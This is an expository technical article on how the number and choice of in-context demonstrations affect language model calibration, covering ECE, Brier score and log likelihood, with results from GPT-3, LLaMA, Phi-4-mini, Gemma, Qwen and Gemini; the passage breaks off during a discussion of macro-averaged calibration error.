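# How the number and correctness of in-context demonstrations change language model calibration

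## Demonstrations, confidence and how calibration is measured

A large language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. People get answers from it by writing a prompt for it to continue. The prompt often begins with demonstrations, which are worked examples that each pair an input with its answer, so that the continuation follows the same pattern. Demonstrations often make a model more accurate, but they also change its confidence in its answers, and not necessarily by the right amount. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right.

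Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, use a small prompt for judging the sentiment of short remarks:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The top two lines are demonstrations, and the last line holds the test question. The model's answer is whichever of "Positive" and "Negative" has the higher probability as the next word. The shot count, k, is the number of demonstrations, so here k = 2. A prompt with no demonstrations is zero-shot.

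The model's weights, the numbers that training has set, stay the same throughout. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made this part of the definition when they introduced GPT-3: the demonstrations serve as conditioning, and no weight updates take place. The probability of an answer builds up token by token. For an answer made of three tokens a, b and c, after a prompt x, it is

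$$P(abc \mid x) = P(a \mid x)\cdot P(b \mid x, a)\cdot P(c \mid x, a, b).$$

The whole prompt x, including the demonstrations, appears in every factor. Removing the demonstrations shortens the text but leaves the weights unchanged, with no trace of the film remarks. Demonstrations therefore affect accuracy and confidence only as part of the input.

### Two kinds of confidence

Answer-token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. It is easy to read off when the labels are single words. Suppose the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.60 and "Negative" 0.15, with the rest spread over words that are not labels. Zhao and colleagues rescale the label probabilities to add up to one, which here gives 0.80 and 0.20, so the answer is "Positive" with 80% confidence.

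Longer answers need a different convention, because each extra token lowers the joint probability. *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a joint probability of 0.36 but a geometric mean of 0.71. The geometric mean is usable as a confidence score, but it isn't the probability of any particular event, so one has to check whether answers that score 0.71 are right 71% of the time.

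Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in the text of its reply. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, showed that a GPT-3 model could learn to add phrases such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence" to its answers, and that these corresponded to fairly accurate probabilities. Models also signal doubt by hedging or declining to answer, but that is harder to score. Stated confidence is the kind that matters to most users, because they see only the text. A program with access to the token probabilities can use either those or stated confidence.

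Stated confidence and token-probability confidence can differ widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how language models behave under reworded prompts, found mean stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token-probability confidence on the same items. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the token probability of a fixed answer also varies with the text before it. Using five open models and four question-answering datasets, they held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probabilities. Token-probability confidence averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which also asked for a confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed which kind of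 confidence had the lower calibration error.

Kim and Kang varied instructions rather than demonstrations. But demonstrations are also text that comes before the answer, so they are likely to shift the answer-token probability even when the answer does not change.

### Expected calibration error

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, an answer given with confidence p has probability p of being right. Calibration therefore has to be judged over many answers. A single wrong answer at 80% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, since a perfectly calibrated model would get about one in five such answers wrong.

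Weather forecasters met this problem long before computer scientists did. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their probability. Among the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, it rained 8 times, or 53%. These forecasts were a little low. Doing the same for every group and averaging the gaps gives the measure that most work on language models reports, expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N answers by confidence into M bins B₁ to B_M, usually of equal width, and computes

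$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here acc(B_m) is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf(B_m) is the average confidence of all answers in the bin. The factor |B_m|/N weights each bin by its share of all N answers. If the 15 rain forecasts averaged 45% confidence, the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.083, and their bin contributes (15/123) × 0.083, or about 0.01. An ECE of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

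The result depends on the number of bins, which researchers choose. In a wide bin, errors in opposite directions cancel, and a narrow bin may hold too few answers to measure accuracy. Si and colleagues report a second measure because of this defect. When Kim and Kang switched between ECE estimators, however, the difference between stated and token confidence changed by only 0.005 to 0.027, while changing the text before the answer changed it by 0.287 on average.

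The absolute value in the formula also removes the sign. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out that a nonzero ECE can mix overconfidence (confidence above accuracy) in some bins with underconfidence in others. ECE therefore doesn't show which way a model errs without its mean confidence as well.

A more serious limitation is that ECE can be perfect even when the confidence scores are useless. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, describes replacing the confidence of every answer with the model's overall accuracy. This reduces ECE to zero without changing accuracy, but users can no longer tell which answers are more likely to be correct.

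Measuring calibration takes little computation. ECE requires only a confidence and a correctness label for each answer, and most benchmarks already supply the labels. But in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public documentation of nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Outside researchers therefore have to do most of the calibration measurement for current models.

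### Brier score and log likelihood

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where p̂ᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Log likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label, so it is never above zero, and higher is better. (Many papers flip the sign and report a loss, the negative log likelihood.)

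Both are proper scoring rules, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If an answer has a probability q of being right and the model reports p, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

and the only part that depends on p is smallest at p = q.

The same split works for a whole set of answers. Group together the answers that share a confidence p_k, let n_k be their number and a_k the share of them that are right. Then, as *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) sets out,

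$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - a_k)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\, a_k(1-a_k).$$

The left-hand sum measures miscalibration. The right-hand sum, called refinement, is small when each group is nearly all right or nearly all wrong. ECE has no refinement term. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) notes that ECE is not derived from any proper scoring rule, whereas log likelihood, like the Brier score, can be split into a term for calibration and a term for how well the predictions separate cases.

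The Brier score and log likelihood reward refinement, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but ECE doesn't. In a made-up example, two models each get 80% of a set of two-label questions right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 80%. The second gives half of its answers a confidence of 95% and the rest 65%, and its accuracy in each half matches its confidence. Both models have an ECE of zero, but the second has a better Brier score (0.138 against 0.160) and a better log likelihood (−0.423 against −0.500, using natural logarithms). Researchers measure refinement alone with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The first model's AUROC is 0.5 and the second's is 0.73.

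### When accuracy improves and ECE gets worse

The measures can disagree about whether demonstrations helped. Take a model that gives all its answers the same confidence, on a task with two labels. Without demonstrations it is right half of the time and its confidence is 55%. With four demonstrations it is right 80% of the time and its confidence is 92%. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.)

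| | No demonstrations | Four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Confidence in every answer | 55% | 92% |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.253 | 0.174 |
| Log likelihood | −0.698 | −0.572 |

All the answers fall into one bin, so ECE is the gap between confidence and accuracy, which more than doubles from 0.05 to 0.12 with demonstrations. The Brier score still improves. By the split above, it is 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2525 without demonstrations and 0.12² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1744 with them. The miscalibration term rises from 0.0025 to 0.0144, but the refinement term falls by more, from 0.25 to 0.16.

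Refinement fell only because the model is right more often with demonstrations. In both conditions every answer gets the same confidence, so the confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A better Brier score after adding demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the confidence has become more trustworthy. In this example, even 100% confidence in every answer would give a four-shot Brier score of 0.20, still better than the zero-shot 0.253. Log likelihood penalizes extreme confidence more heavily. At 99% confidence it would be −0.929, well below its zero-shot value, and at 100% a single wrong answer would make it minus infinity.

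Which measure matters depends on how the model is used. The demonstrations help someone who just takes the model's answers. They hurt someone who uses its confidence to decide which answers to check, because a confidence of 92% is now 12 points off, compared with a 5-point error before. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) observed this pattern in LLaMA models, where accuracy and calibration error rose together at low shot counts.

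### A lower bound on ECE

With a single bin, ECE equals the gap between overall accuracy and mean confidence. With more bins it can be larger but never smaller. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr|.$$

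On the right-hand side, the weighted accuracies add up to the overall accuracy and the weighted confidences to the mean confidence. Hence

$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge \bigl|\text{overall accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}\bigr|,$$

whatever the number of bins and wherever their edges lie. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove an equivalent statement. Their version weighs the average confidence on wrong answers against the average doubt on right ones, and the difference between those two quantities, each multiplied by how often it applies, works out to mean confidence minus accuracy.

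ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy when no two bins err in opposite directions. Otherwise, ECE can be much larger than the gap. Suppose half of the answers have 90% confidence and are right 70% of the time, while the other half have 60% confidence and are right 80% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the gap is zero, but ECE is 0.20. A large gap therefore proves bad calibration, but a small one doesn't prove that calibration is good.

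This bound can be used to check published numbers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports mean stated confidence 60 to 78 points above accuracy, so the ECE of those stated confidences must be at least 0.60, regardless of how they are binned. The bound also limits how far confidence can be from accuracy after demonstrations are added. If they raise accuracy from 50% to 80%, and ECE is to stay at 0.05 or less, mean confidence must end up between 75% and 85%. In the example above it started at 55%, so the model would be badly underconfident if its confidence didn't rise. A rise in confidence is therefore a fault only if it overshoots accuracy.

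### Two meanings of "calibration"

Much of the literature on demonstrations uses "calibration" to mean correcting a model's bias toward particular labels, rather than matching its confidence to its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that a prompt can bias a model toward one label even before it includes a real question, for instance because that label appears more often among the demonstrations. To measure this bias, they kept the two demonstrations from the sentiment prompt and replaced the test input, "Amazing.", with the content-free input "N/A". GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, whereas an unbiased model would give it 50%.

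Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability that the same label received on the empty input, and picks the label with the larger result. Suppose a new remark gets 58% "Positive" and 42% "Negative". Dividing gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". This moves the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. On GPT-3 and GPT-2, the procedure raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

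Contextual calibration also aims to improve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues took the name from measuring instruments, because they wanted to adjust a language model before use, as one zeroes a weighing scale. They say in a footnote that this goal is distinct from statistical calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that several earlier papers use "calibration" for methods that improve accuracy. A clearer name for such methods is prompt-bias correction.

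A prompt-bias correction can succeed completely and still leave the confidence wrong. Suppose that after correction a model gives both labels equal probability on the input "N/A", picks each label half of the time, and is right on 80% of real questions at a confidence of 92%. The prompt bias is gone, but ECE is 0.12. The correction can't detect this error because it never compares the model's answers with the correct ones. Recalibration adjusts confidence after the fact to match accuracy, so it needs questions with known answers. Its best-known form, the temperature scaling of Guo and colleagues, divides the model's raw label scores by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities. This changes the model's confidence but not its answers, whereas contextual calibration works by changing the answers.

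## How calibration changes as demonstrations are added

Accuracy usually rises with the number of demonstrations, but the change in calibration error varies by task. On some tasks the error rises over the first few demonstrations and then falls, on others it falls from the start, and on at least one it rises and stays high. In the newest measurements, from 2026, calibration improves slightly on average as demonstrations are added, but it differs much more between tasks and between models than between numbers of demonstrations.

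These experiments all take confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens. They leave open how stated confidence changes with the number of demonstrations.

### GPT-3 with 2 to 64 demonstrations

Si and colleagues tested the widest range of numbers of demonstrations. Their GPT-3 model, code-davinci-002 from 2022, answered questions from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. The model wrote short free-form answers without a passage to consult, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference.

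| Demonstrations | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 0.117 | 0.208 | 0.233 |
| 4 | 38.3% | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.236 |
| 8 | 38.8% | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.237 |
| 16 | 40.5% | 0.189 | 0.233 | 0.241 |
| 64 | 42.8% | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rises at every step, by 5.8 points in total. ECE doubles between two and eight demonstrations and then falls, but at 64 it is still slightly above its starting value.

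The last column is the Brier score, a(1 − a), that GPT-3 would get if it gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy a. At eight demonstrations, giving every answer 39% confidence would have scored better than GPT-3's own confidence, 0.237 against 0.255. At the other four shot counts, GPT-3's own confidence scored better than the constant, though only narrowly at 16.

Most of the loss in calibration happened between four and eight demonstrations. ECE rose by 0.11 while accuracy hardly changed (38.3% to 38.8%), so the confidence scores probably changed a great deal. The Brier score supports this reading and makes it unlikely that the choice of bins produced the rise in ECE. The miscalibration part of a Brier score is at least the square of the ECE. This lower bound rose from 0.018 to 0.060, and the Brier score rose by about the same amount, from 0.210 to 0.255.

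The number of demonstrations may not explain the peak at eight. Si and colleagues report one value per shot count, with no spread over different sets of demonstrations, so an unlucky set of eight could have produced the same peak. Other experiments in their paper show how much the choice of examples can matter when the number is fixed. In a test of gender bias that always used 16 demonstrations, GPT-3's accuracy on ambiguous questions with a counter-stereotypical answer was 81.1% with a balanced set and 42.4% when all 16 examples confirmed the stereotype. Moving the counter-stereotypical examples of the balanced set to the end of the prompt gave 73.2%. These are accuracies, not calibration errors, and the one-sided set was deliberately extreme. Still, a curve with a single prompt at each point mixes the effect of the number of demonstrations with the effect of which ones were chosen.

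Other work cites *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) for the claim that ECE falls steadily as k grows. That claim doesn't carry over to Natural Questions, because Kadavath et al. evaluated multiple-choice questions, where the prompt lists the possible answers and the model only has to divide its probability among them. With free-form answers, demonstrations also affect the answer's wording and length, and the confidence score depends on both. ECE could therefore fall steadily on multiple-choice questions and still peak at eight shots on Natural Questions.

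### LLaMA with zero to eight demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaMA models from 2023 with zero to eight demonstrations, so their results show the effect of adding the first one. In the abstract of the 2023 workshop version, they warned that the trade-off between accuracy and calibration may get worse with more examples, but in the version published in 2024 they describe a rise in miscalibration followed by an improvement.

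The 2024 description fits SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. ECE was 0.083 without demonstrations, 0.163 with one, and 0.080 with eight. A single demonstration about doubled the calibration error, and the "improvement" from adding seven more only returned it to its starting level, since the difference between 0.083 and 0.080 is too small to count as a gain. Someone who tested only two of these counts could therefore conclude that demonstrations have no effect on calibration (zero and eight) or that they do serious harm (zero and one).

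Some of the other rows show a different pattern. On AGNews, a news topic classification task, calibration improved immediately, without an initial rise in ECE. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, ECE rose from 0.048 to 0.289 and did not come back down, which means the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from about 5 to 29 percentage points.

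CommonsenseQA is a poor test of how the number of demonstrations affects calibration, however, because the demonstrations in the reasoning tasks also included explanations. Without demonstrations the model answers directly, but with them it follows their pattern and writes several sentences of explanation before the answer. Kim and Kang's experiments showed that changing the text before an answer can shift its token probability by tens of points even when the answer stays the same. Going from zero to one demonstration therefore adds both a demonstration and an explanation before the model's answer, and either could have raised the ECE.

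Comparing only the prompts with demonstrations avoids part of this problem, since all of them contain explanations. Among these prompts, the error on CommonsenseQA had not come back down by eight shots, which suggests that adding demonstrations does not repair calibration in general, even though it did on SST-2. It is still unclear whether the error would have risen at all with demonstrations that showed only questions and answers.

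The pattern "calibration first gets worse and then better" describes one row well but should not serve as a rule. Dhar and colleagues (2026), discussed below, summarize the same experiments as showing no predictable pattern.

### Instruction-tuned models with little data

LLaMA was a base model, trained only to continue text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, asked whether a model tuned to follow instructions is better calibrated when only a few labelled examples are available. They compared ways of using those examples, including demonstrations in the prompt and fine-tuning (further training of the weights), and found miscalibration with every method. Adding demonstrations clearly lowered ECE on only two of seven datasets.

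That count depends on a column of ECE values that can't all be ordinary ECEs. One entry lists an ECE of 0.915 with an accuracy of 95% and a negative log likelihood of 0.135, which are inconsistent if they describe the same predictions.

To see why, let tᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the true label of question i. If the answer is right, its confidence is tᵢ, which falls short of 1 by 1 − tᵢ. If the answer is wrong, its confidence is at most 1 − tᵢ, because the probabilities of all labels together can't exceed 1. Either way, confidence misses the outcome by at most 1 − tᵢ. Grouping answers into bins lets errors cancel but never adds to them, so

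$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i \;\le\; 1 - e^{-\mathrm{NLL}},$$

where NLL is the negative log likelihood. The second inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average. An NLL of 0.135 gives 1 − e^(−0.135) = 0.126. The ECE can be 0.126 at most, about a seventh of the printed value. Logarithms to base 2 or base 10 would not rescue it: the limit would then be 0.089 or 0.267.

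Several explanations would fit the numbers. The entry could be a percentage, in which case the ECE is 0.915%, which is excellent calibration. It could be the mean confidence, since 0.915 is a plausible average for a model with 95% accuracy, and then a lower value in that column wouldn't mean better calibration. Or the ECE could come from raw answer probabilities and the log likelihood from probabilities rescaled over the labels. A raw probability averaging 3.5%, compared with 95% accuracy, would give a gap of 0.915.

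The two-out-of-seven result deserves little weight as evidence about shot counts until someone recomputes it from the predictions. Results from newer models do support the broader finding that instruction tuning doesn't make a model well calibrated with few examples.

### Newer models

In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) propose a method for correcting a model's confidence. To test it, they also measured the models without it. They used three small open models (Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, Google's Gemma-4-E4B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B) and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they accessed through its commercial interface. The eight tasks range from answering medical exam questions to spotting toxic comments. Each task has a fixed list of labels whose probabilities add up to one.

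Accuracy typically rose with more demonstrations, but uncorrected ECE improved only mildly on average. Dhar and colleagues take this to mean that extra demonstrations mostly help the model get answers right and do little to align its confidence with its accuracy. The way ECE is calculated supports this interpretation. If a model is overconfident in every bin and its accuracy rises by five points while its confidence stays the same, ECE falls by five points. A much smaller fall means that confidence also rose, offsetting most of the effect of higher accuracy on ECE.

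Their averages suggest that the improvement is mild. Across the three open models and all eight tasks, mean ECE was 0.190 for prompts with 3 to 10 demonstrations and 0.181 for prompts with 5 to 15. The midpoints of those ranges are 6.5 and 10, so ECE fell by roughly 0.0025 per extra demonstration. If the trend were linear, which is a simplification, going from 3 demonstrations to 15 would lower ECE by about 0.03 and leave most of the error in place. The Brier score fell in about the same proportion, from 0.451 to 0.432.

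An average can hide tasks that move in opposite directions. When models labelled Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, ECE rose and fell at the higher shot counts. On When2Call, which tests whether a model should call an outside tool, ECE got worse with more demonstrations while accuracy stayed level. The longer prompt therefore costs more and makes the confidence less reliable, on a task where a program might use that confidence to decide when to ask a person.

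Phi-4-mini's probabilities on When2Call were also bad in absolute terms. Dhar and colleagues use a form of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all labels, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2. Giving each of K labels the same probability scores 1 − 1/K, which is 0.667 for the three labels of When2Call. With randomly chosen demonstrations, Phi-4-mini scored 0.814, which is worse than giving each label equal probability. The same happened on WildGuard, a safety-classification task with 15 labels, where equal probabilities would score 0.933 and Phi-4-mini scored 1.138. Gemma and Qwen scored well below the equal-probability score on both tasks.

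The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash come from 5, 6 and 8 demonstrations on four of the tasks, a range too narrow to show a trend in k. With randomly chosen demonstrations, its mean ECE was 0.122, so a few demonstrations did not leave this widely used commercial model well calibrated. Evidence on such models will probably remain limited. Gemini's interface returns at most 20 token probabilities per call, and Dhar and colleagues say they tested only one proprietary model because of cost and restricted access to probabilities.

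### Hundreds of demonstrations, and models that reason first

These experiments used at most 64 demonstrations, in the 2022 results for GPT-3. The averaged results for the newer open models stop at 15. Many current models accept prompts long enough for hundreds of demonstrations, but none of these studies measured calibration with that many.

Extrapolating the existing curves to more demonstrations is unreliable. If ECE kept falling by 0.0025 per demonstration, the average for the three open models would reach zero at around 80 demonstrations, which is implausible. The GPT-3 results don't support such a decline, since ECE was slightly higher at 64 demonstrations than at two.

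There is a statistical reason to expect more from very long prompts. A model processes its demonstrations in order, and at each one it assigns probabilities to the labels before it reaches the correct label. The prompt therefore contains a record of how often the model's predictions would have been right. With few demonstrations that record is too short to be of much use. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the share of right predictions over k independent demonstrations has a standard error of

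$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{k}},$$

which is 20 percentage points for k = 4, 10 points for k = 16, 5 points for k = 64 and 2 points for k = 400. Four demonstrations can hardly distinguish a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is nearly always right, whereas four hundred can. (Real predictions are not independent, because each one depends on the demonstrations before it, so these figures are approximate.)

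Dhar and colleagues found that all the recalibration methods they plotted did better with more demonstrations, because these methods compare the model's predictions with the labels in the prompt. The model's uncorrected confidence improved much less with the same demonstrations in its input. Up to 15 shots, the prompt contained usable information about how overconfident the model was, but the model's own probabilities reflected little of it. Hundreds of demonstrations would add information, but we can't assume from this evidence that the model's probabilities would adjust without recalibration.

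There is a similar gap in the evidence on reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason at length before it answers, but Dhar and colleagues limited it and the open models to a single output token per call, so their results describe immediate answers. When a model reasons first, the text before its final answer often already determines that answer, so the answer-token probability may be close to 1 regardless of the number of demonstrations. If so, adding demonstrations could still change accuracy but would barely change the token probability. The explanations in the CommonsenseQA prompts given to LLaMA are an early and much weaker version of this situation, and calibration there was poor. That is a reason to measure reasoning models separately, but it isn't enough to predict how well calibrated they would be.

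### What could explain the disagreement

Differences in the number of demonstrations tested explain part of the disagreement. LLaMA's calibration error on SST-2 peaked at one demonstration and had gone by eight. The experiments on newer models report averages that begin at three demonstrations, so they would not show any peak at one. A sharp rise at the first demonstration followed by a slow decline is compatible with both sets of results. It doesn't explain the GPT-3 results, where the rise came between four and eight demonstrations.

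The first demonstration may have a distinct effect because it shows the model what form an answer should take. Before that, much of the probability may go to words that aren't labels. In a hypothetical sentiment task, a model without demonstrations gives "Positive" 0.30 and "Negative" 0.10, with 0.60 spread over other words. After one demonstration, it gives them 0.72 and 0.24. A study that rescales the two labels to add up to one, as Dhar and colleagues do, would record no effect, because confidence is 75% both times. With raw probabilities, confidence rises from 30% to 72%, though the model's preference between the labels has not changed. Whether ECE rises or falls would then depend on the accuracy.

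Free-form answers have no list of labels to rescale over, and they are harder to grade. Under exact matching, "JFK" is wrong if the reference answer is "John F. Kennedy". Demonstrations show the expected style, so they can raise accuracy without adding knowledge. Some of the apparent overconfidence in such tests may also be confidence in answers that a person would accept. Measured calibration also depends on how confidence is computed. On Natural Questions, Si and colleagues got an ECE of 0.143 when they based GPT-3's confidence on agreement between repeated samples, and 0.189 when they used token probabilities. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, token probabilities gave the lower ECE, 0.038 against 0.119 for agreement between samples.

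That pair of results also shows how much depends on the task. With token probabilities, the same GPT-3 model had an ECE of 0.038 on TriviaQA, 0.189 on Natural Questions and 0.250 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. This range is wider than the one produced by changing the shot count from 2 to 64. Phi-4-mini varied even more across tasks in the measurements by Dhar and colleagues, here with randomly chosen demonstrations:

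| Task | Number of labels | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual statements in Amazon reviews | 2 | 78.0% | 0.153 |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 2 | 72.6% | 0.199 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 69.7% | 0.218 |
| Choice of tool (MetaTool) | 47 | 61.8% | 0.230 |
| User intent (MASSIVE) | 60 | 58.5% | 0.212 |
| Whether to call a tool (When2Call) | 3 | 52.6% | 0.364 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 4 | 52.5% | 0.218 |
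| Safety categories (WildGuard) | 15 | 26.4% | 0.465 |

ECE is highest where accuracy is low, though MedQA and When2Call have very different ECEs at the same accuracy. Mean confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the ECE, so it was at most 93% on the Amazon task and 73% on WildGuard. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was close to these limits and dropped by about 20 points from the easiest task to the hardest, while its accuracy dropped by more than 50. In that case, demonstrations improve calibration mainly on tasks where they raise accuracy a lot, and two studies with different tasks can easily find opposite trends.

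The share of a task's labels that k demonstrations can cover depends on how many labels the task has. Eight demonstrations of a two-label task will nearly always show both labels several times. Fifteen demonstrations of the intent task can show at most 15 of its 60 labels, so most possible answers never appear in the prompt. Dhar and colleagues' mean ECE for 3 to 10 demonstrations rose from 0.190 to 0.214 when they included only tasks with five or more labels. Choosing demonstrations similar to the test question helps considerably on such tasks. On the intent task, it halved Phi-4-mini's ECE, to 0.107, at the same shot counts.

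Model size does not clearly explain the differences in calibration between models. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2023 that the trade-off between accuracy and calibration may get worse in larger models. Among the newer models, mean ECE with random demonstrations was 0.257 for Phi-4-mini, 0.209 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.102 for Qwen3.5-9B, the largest of the three. But Qwen3.5-9B also had a lower ECE than Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four tasks used to test both, averaging 0.079 against 0.122. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the shot counts were not matched exactly and Google does not publish Gemini's size. It does show that a commercial model is not necessarily better calibrated than one with nine billion parameters. Training after the initial text-prediction stage may matter more than size, but none of these experiments isolates its effect.

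Some of the disagreement may be noise. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy of a bin of 30 answers, each with an 80% chance of being right, will differ from the bin's confidence by about 6 percentage points on average. Dhar and colleagues used a smoothed version of ECE to get steadier estimates, and averaged over ten random seeds with 300 questions each for most tasks. Phi-4-mini's ECE still had a standard deviation of about 0.02 between seeds, which is as much as it would change with eight more demonstrations at the average rate. A single run at each shot count can't detect a trend that small. It could detect a change as large as GPT-3's between four and eight demonstrations, but finding out whether the shot count caused the change would require testing several different sets of eight demonstrations.

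## Why accuracy and confidence can move apart

A common-sense explanation for the mismatch is that the first few demonstrations raise the model's confidence even on questions it can't solve. They show the model which task it is doing and which words count as labels, and this concentrates its probability on a few possible answers for every question of that type.

There is good evidence that demonstrations identify the labels and concentrate probability, but the evidence for the claim about unsolved questions is much weaker. Part of the calibration error is also underconfidence, which this explanation doesn't predict.

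### What the first demonstration changes

Zhang and colleagues used entropy to measure how spread out the next-word probabilities of LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model, were on AGNews, the four-topic news task. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, is zero when one word has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

| Demonstrations | Entropy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.92 | 0.214 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.821 |
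| 8 | 0.44 | 0.865 |

The first demonstration produced 94% of the total fall in entropy and 93% of the rise in confidence, although it showed only one of the four topics.

The zero-shot values must include words other than the four labels. Over four labels alone, entropy can be at most ln 4 = 1.39 and the highest probability must be at least 0.25, and the zero-shot values break both limits. Their entropy of 3.92 equals that of about 50 equally likely words, while the entropy of 0.65 after the first demonstration equals that of about two. The first demonstration therefore mostly moved probability away from words that were never valid answers. That fits the claim that demonstrations identify the labels, but it doesn't show that the model became surer of one topic over another.

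On this task the concentration also did no harm, since ECE on AGNews improved from the first demonstration on.

### Repeating one example

Demonstrations also make a prompt longer, and the extra text might have an effect of its own. Zhang and colleagues tested this on SST-2, the film-review task, by giving LLaMA-7B three prompts with eight entries each.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Eight different labelled examples | 0.954 | 0.064 |
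| One labelled example, eight times | 0.820 | 0.111 |
| The input of one example, eight times, without its label | 0.607 | 0.219 |

Length alone can't explain the benefit. Adding the label to eight copies of the same input raised accuracy by 21 points and halved the ECE, even though the eight copies held no more information than one.

Replacing the copies with different examples added another 13 points of accuracy. This step both varied the inputs and introduced the second label, since eight copies of one example show only one of the two labels. The missing label could matter because GPT-3, at least, is biased toward labels that appear often in its prompt. A prompt that repeated one positive and one negative example four times each would separate the two effects.

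The ECE values also imply that mean confidence was at most 0.826 with the unlabelled copies and at least 0.890 with eight different examples. So the better demonstrations raised mean confidence by at least 6 points and accuracy by 35 points, and calibration improved.

### Confidence in wrong answers

The explanation depends on what happens to questions that the model gets wrong. If confidence rose only on questions that the demonstrations helped to solve, the rise would be justified. Zhang and colleagues examined confident errors in 100 sampled CommonsenseQA examples, which is enough to show that such errors occur but too few to measure a trend. If 20 of 100 answers are confident errors, chance alone makes that number vary by about 4 either way, and two independent samples would have to differ by about 11 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The demonstrations for this task also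 contained written explanations, which may themselves affect confidence.

It is more informative to average the confidence of wrong answers separately from that of right ones. The macro-average calibration error (MacroCE) does this. With c_right as the mean confidence of right answers and c_wrong as that of wrong ones, it is

$$\mathrm{MacroCE} = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-c_{\text{right}}) + c_{\text{wrong}}\bigr] = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\,(c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

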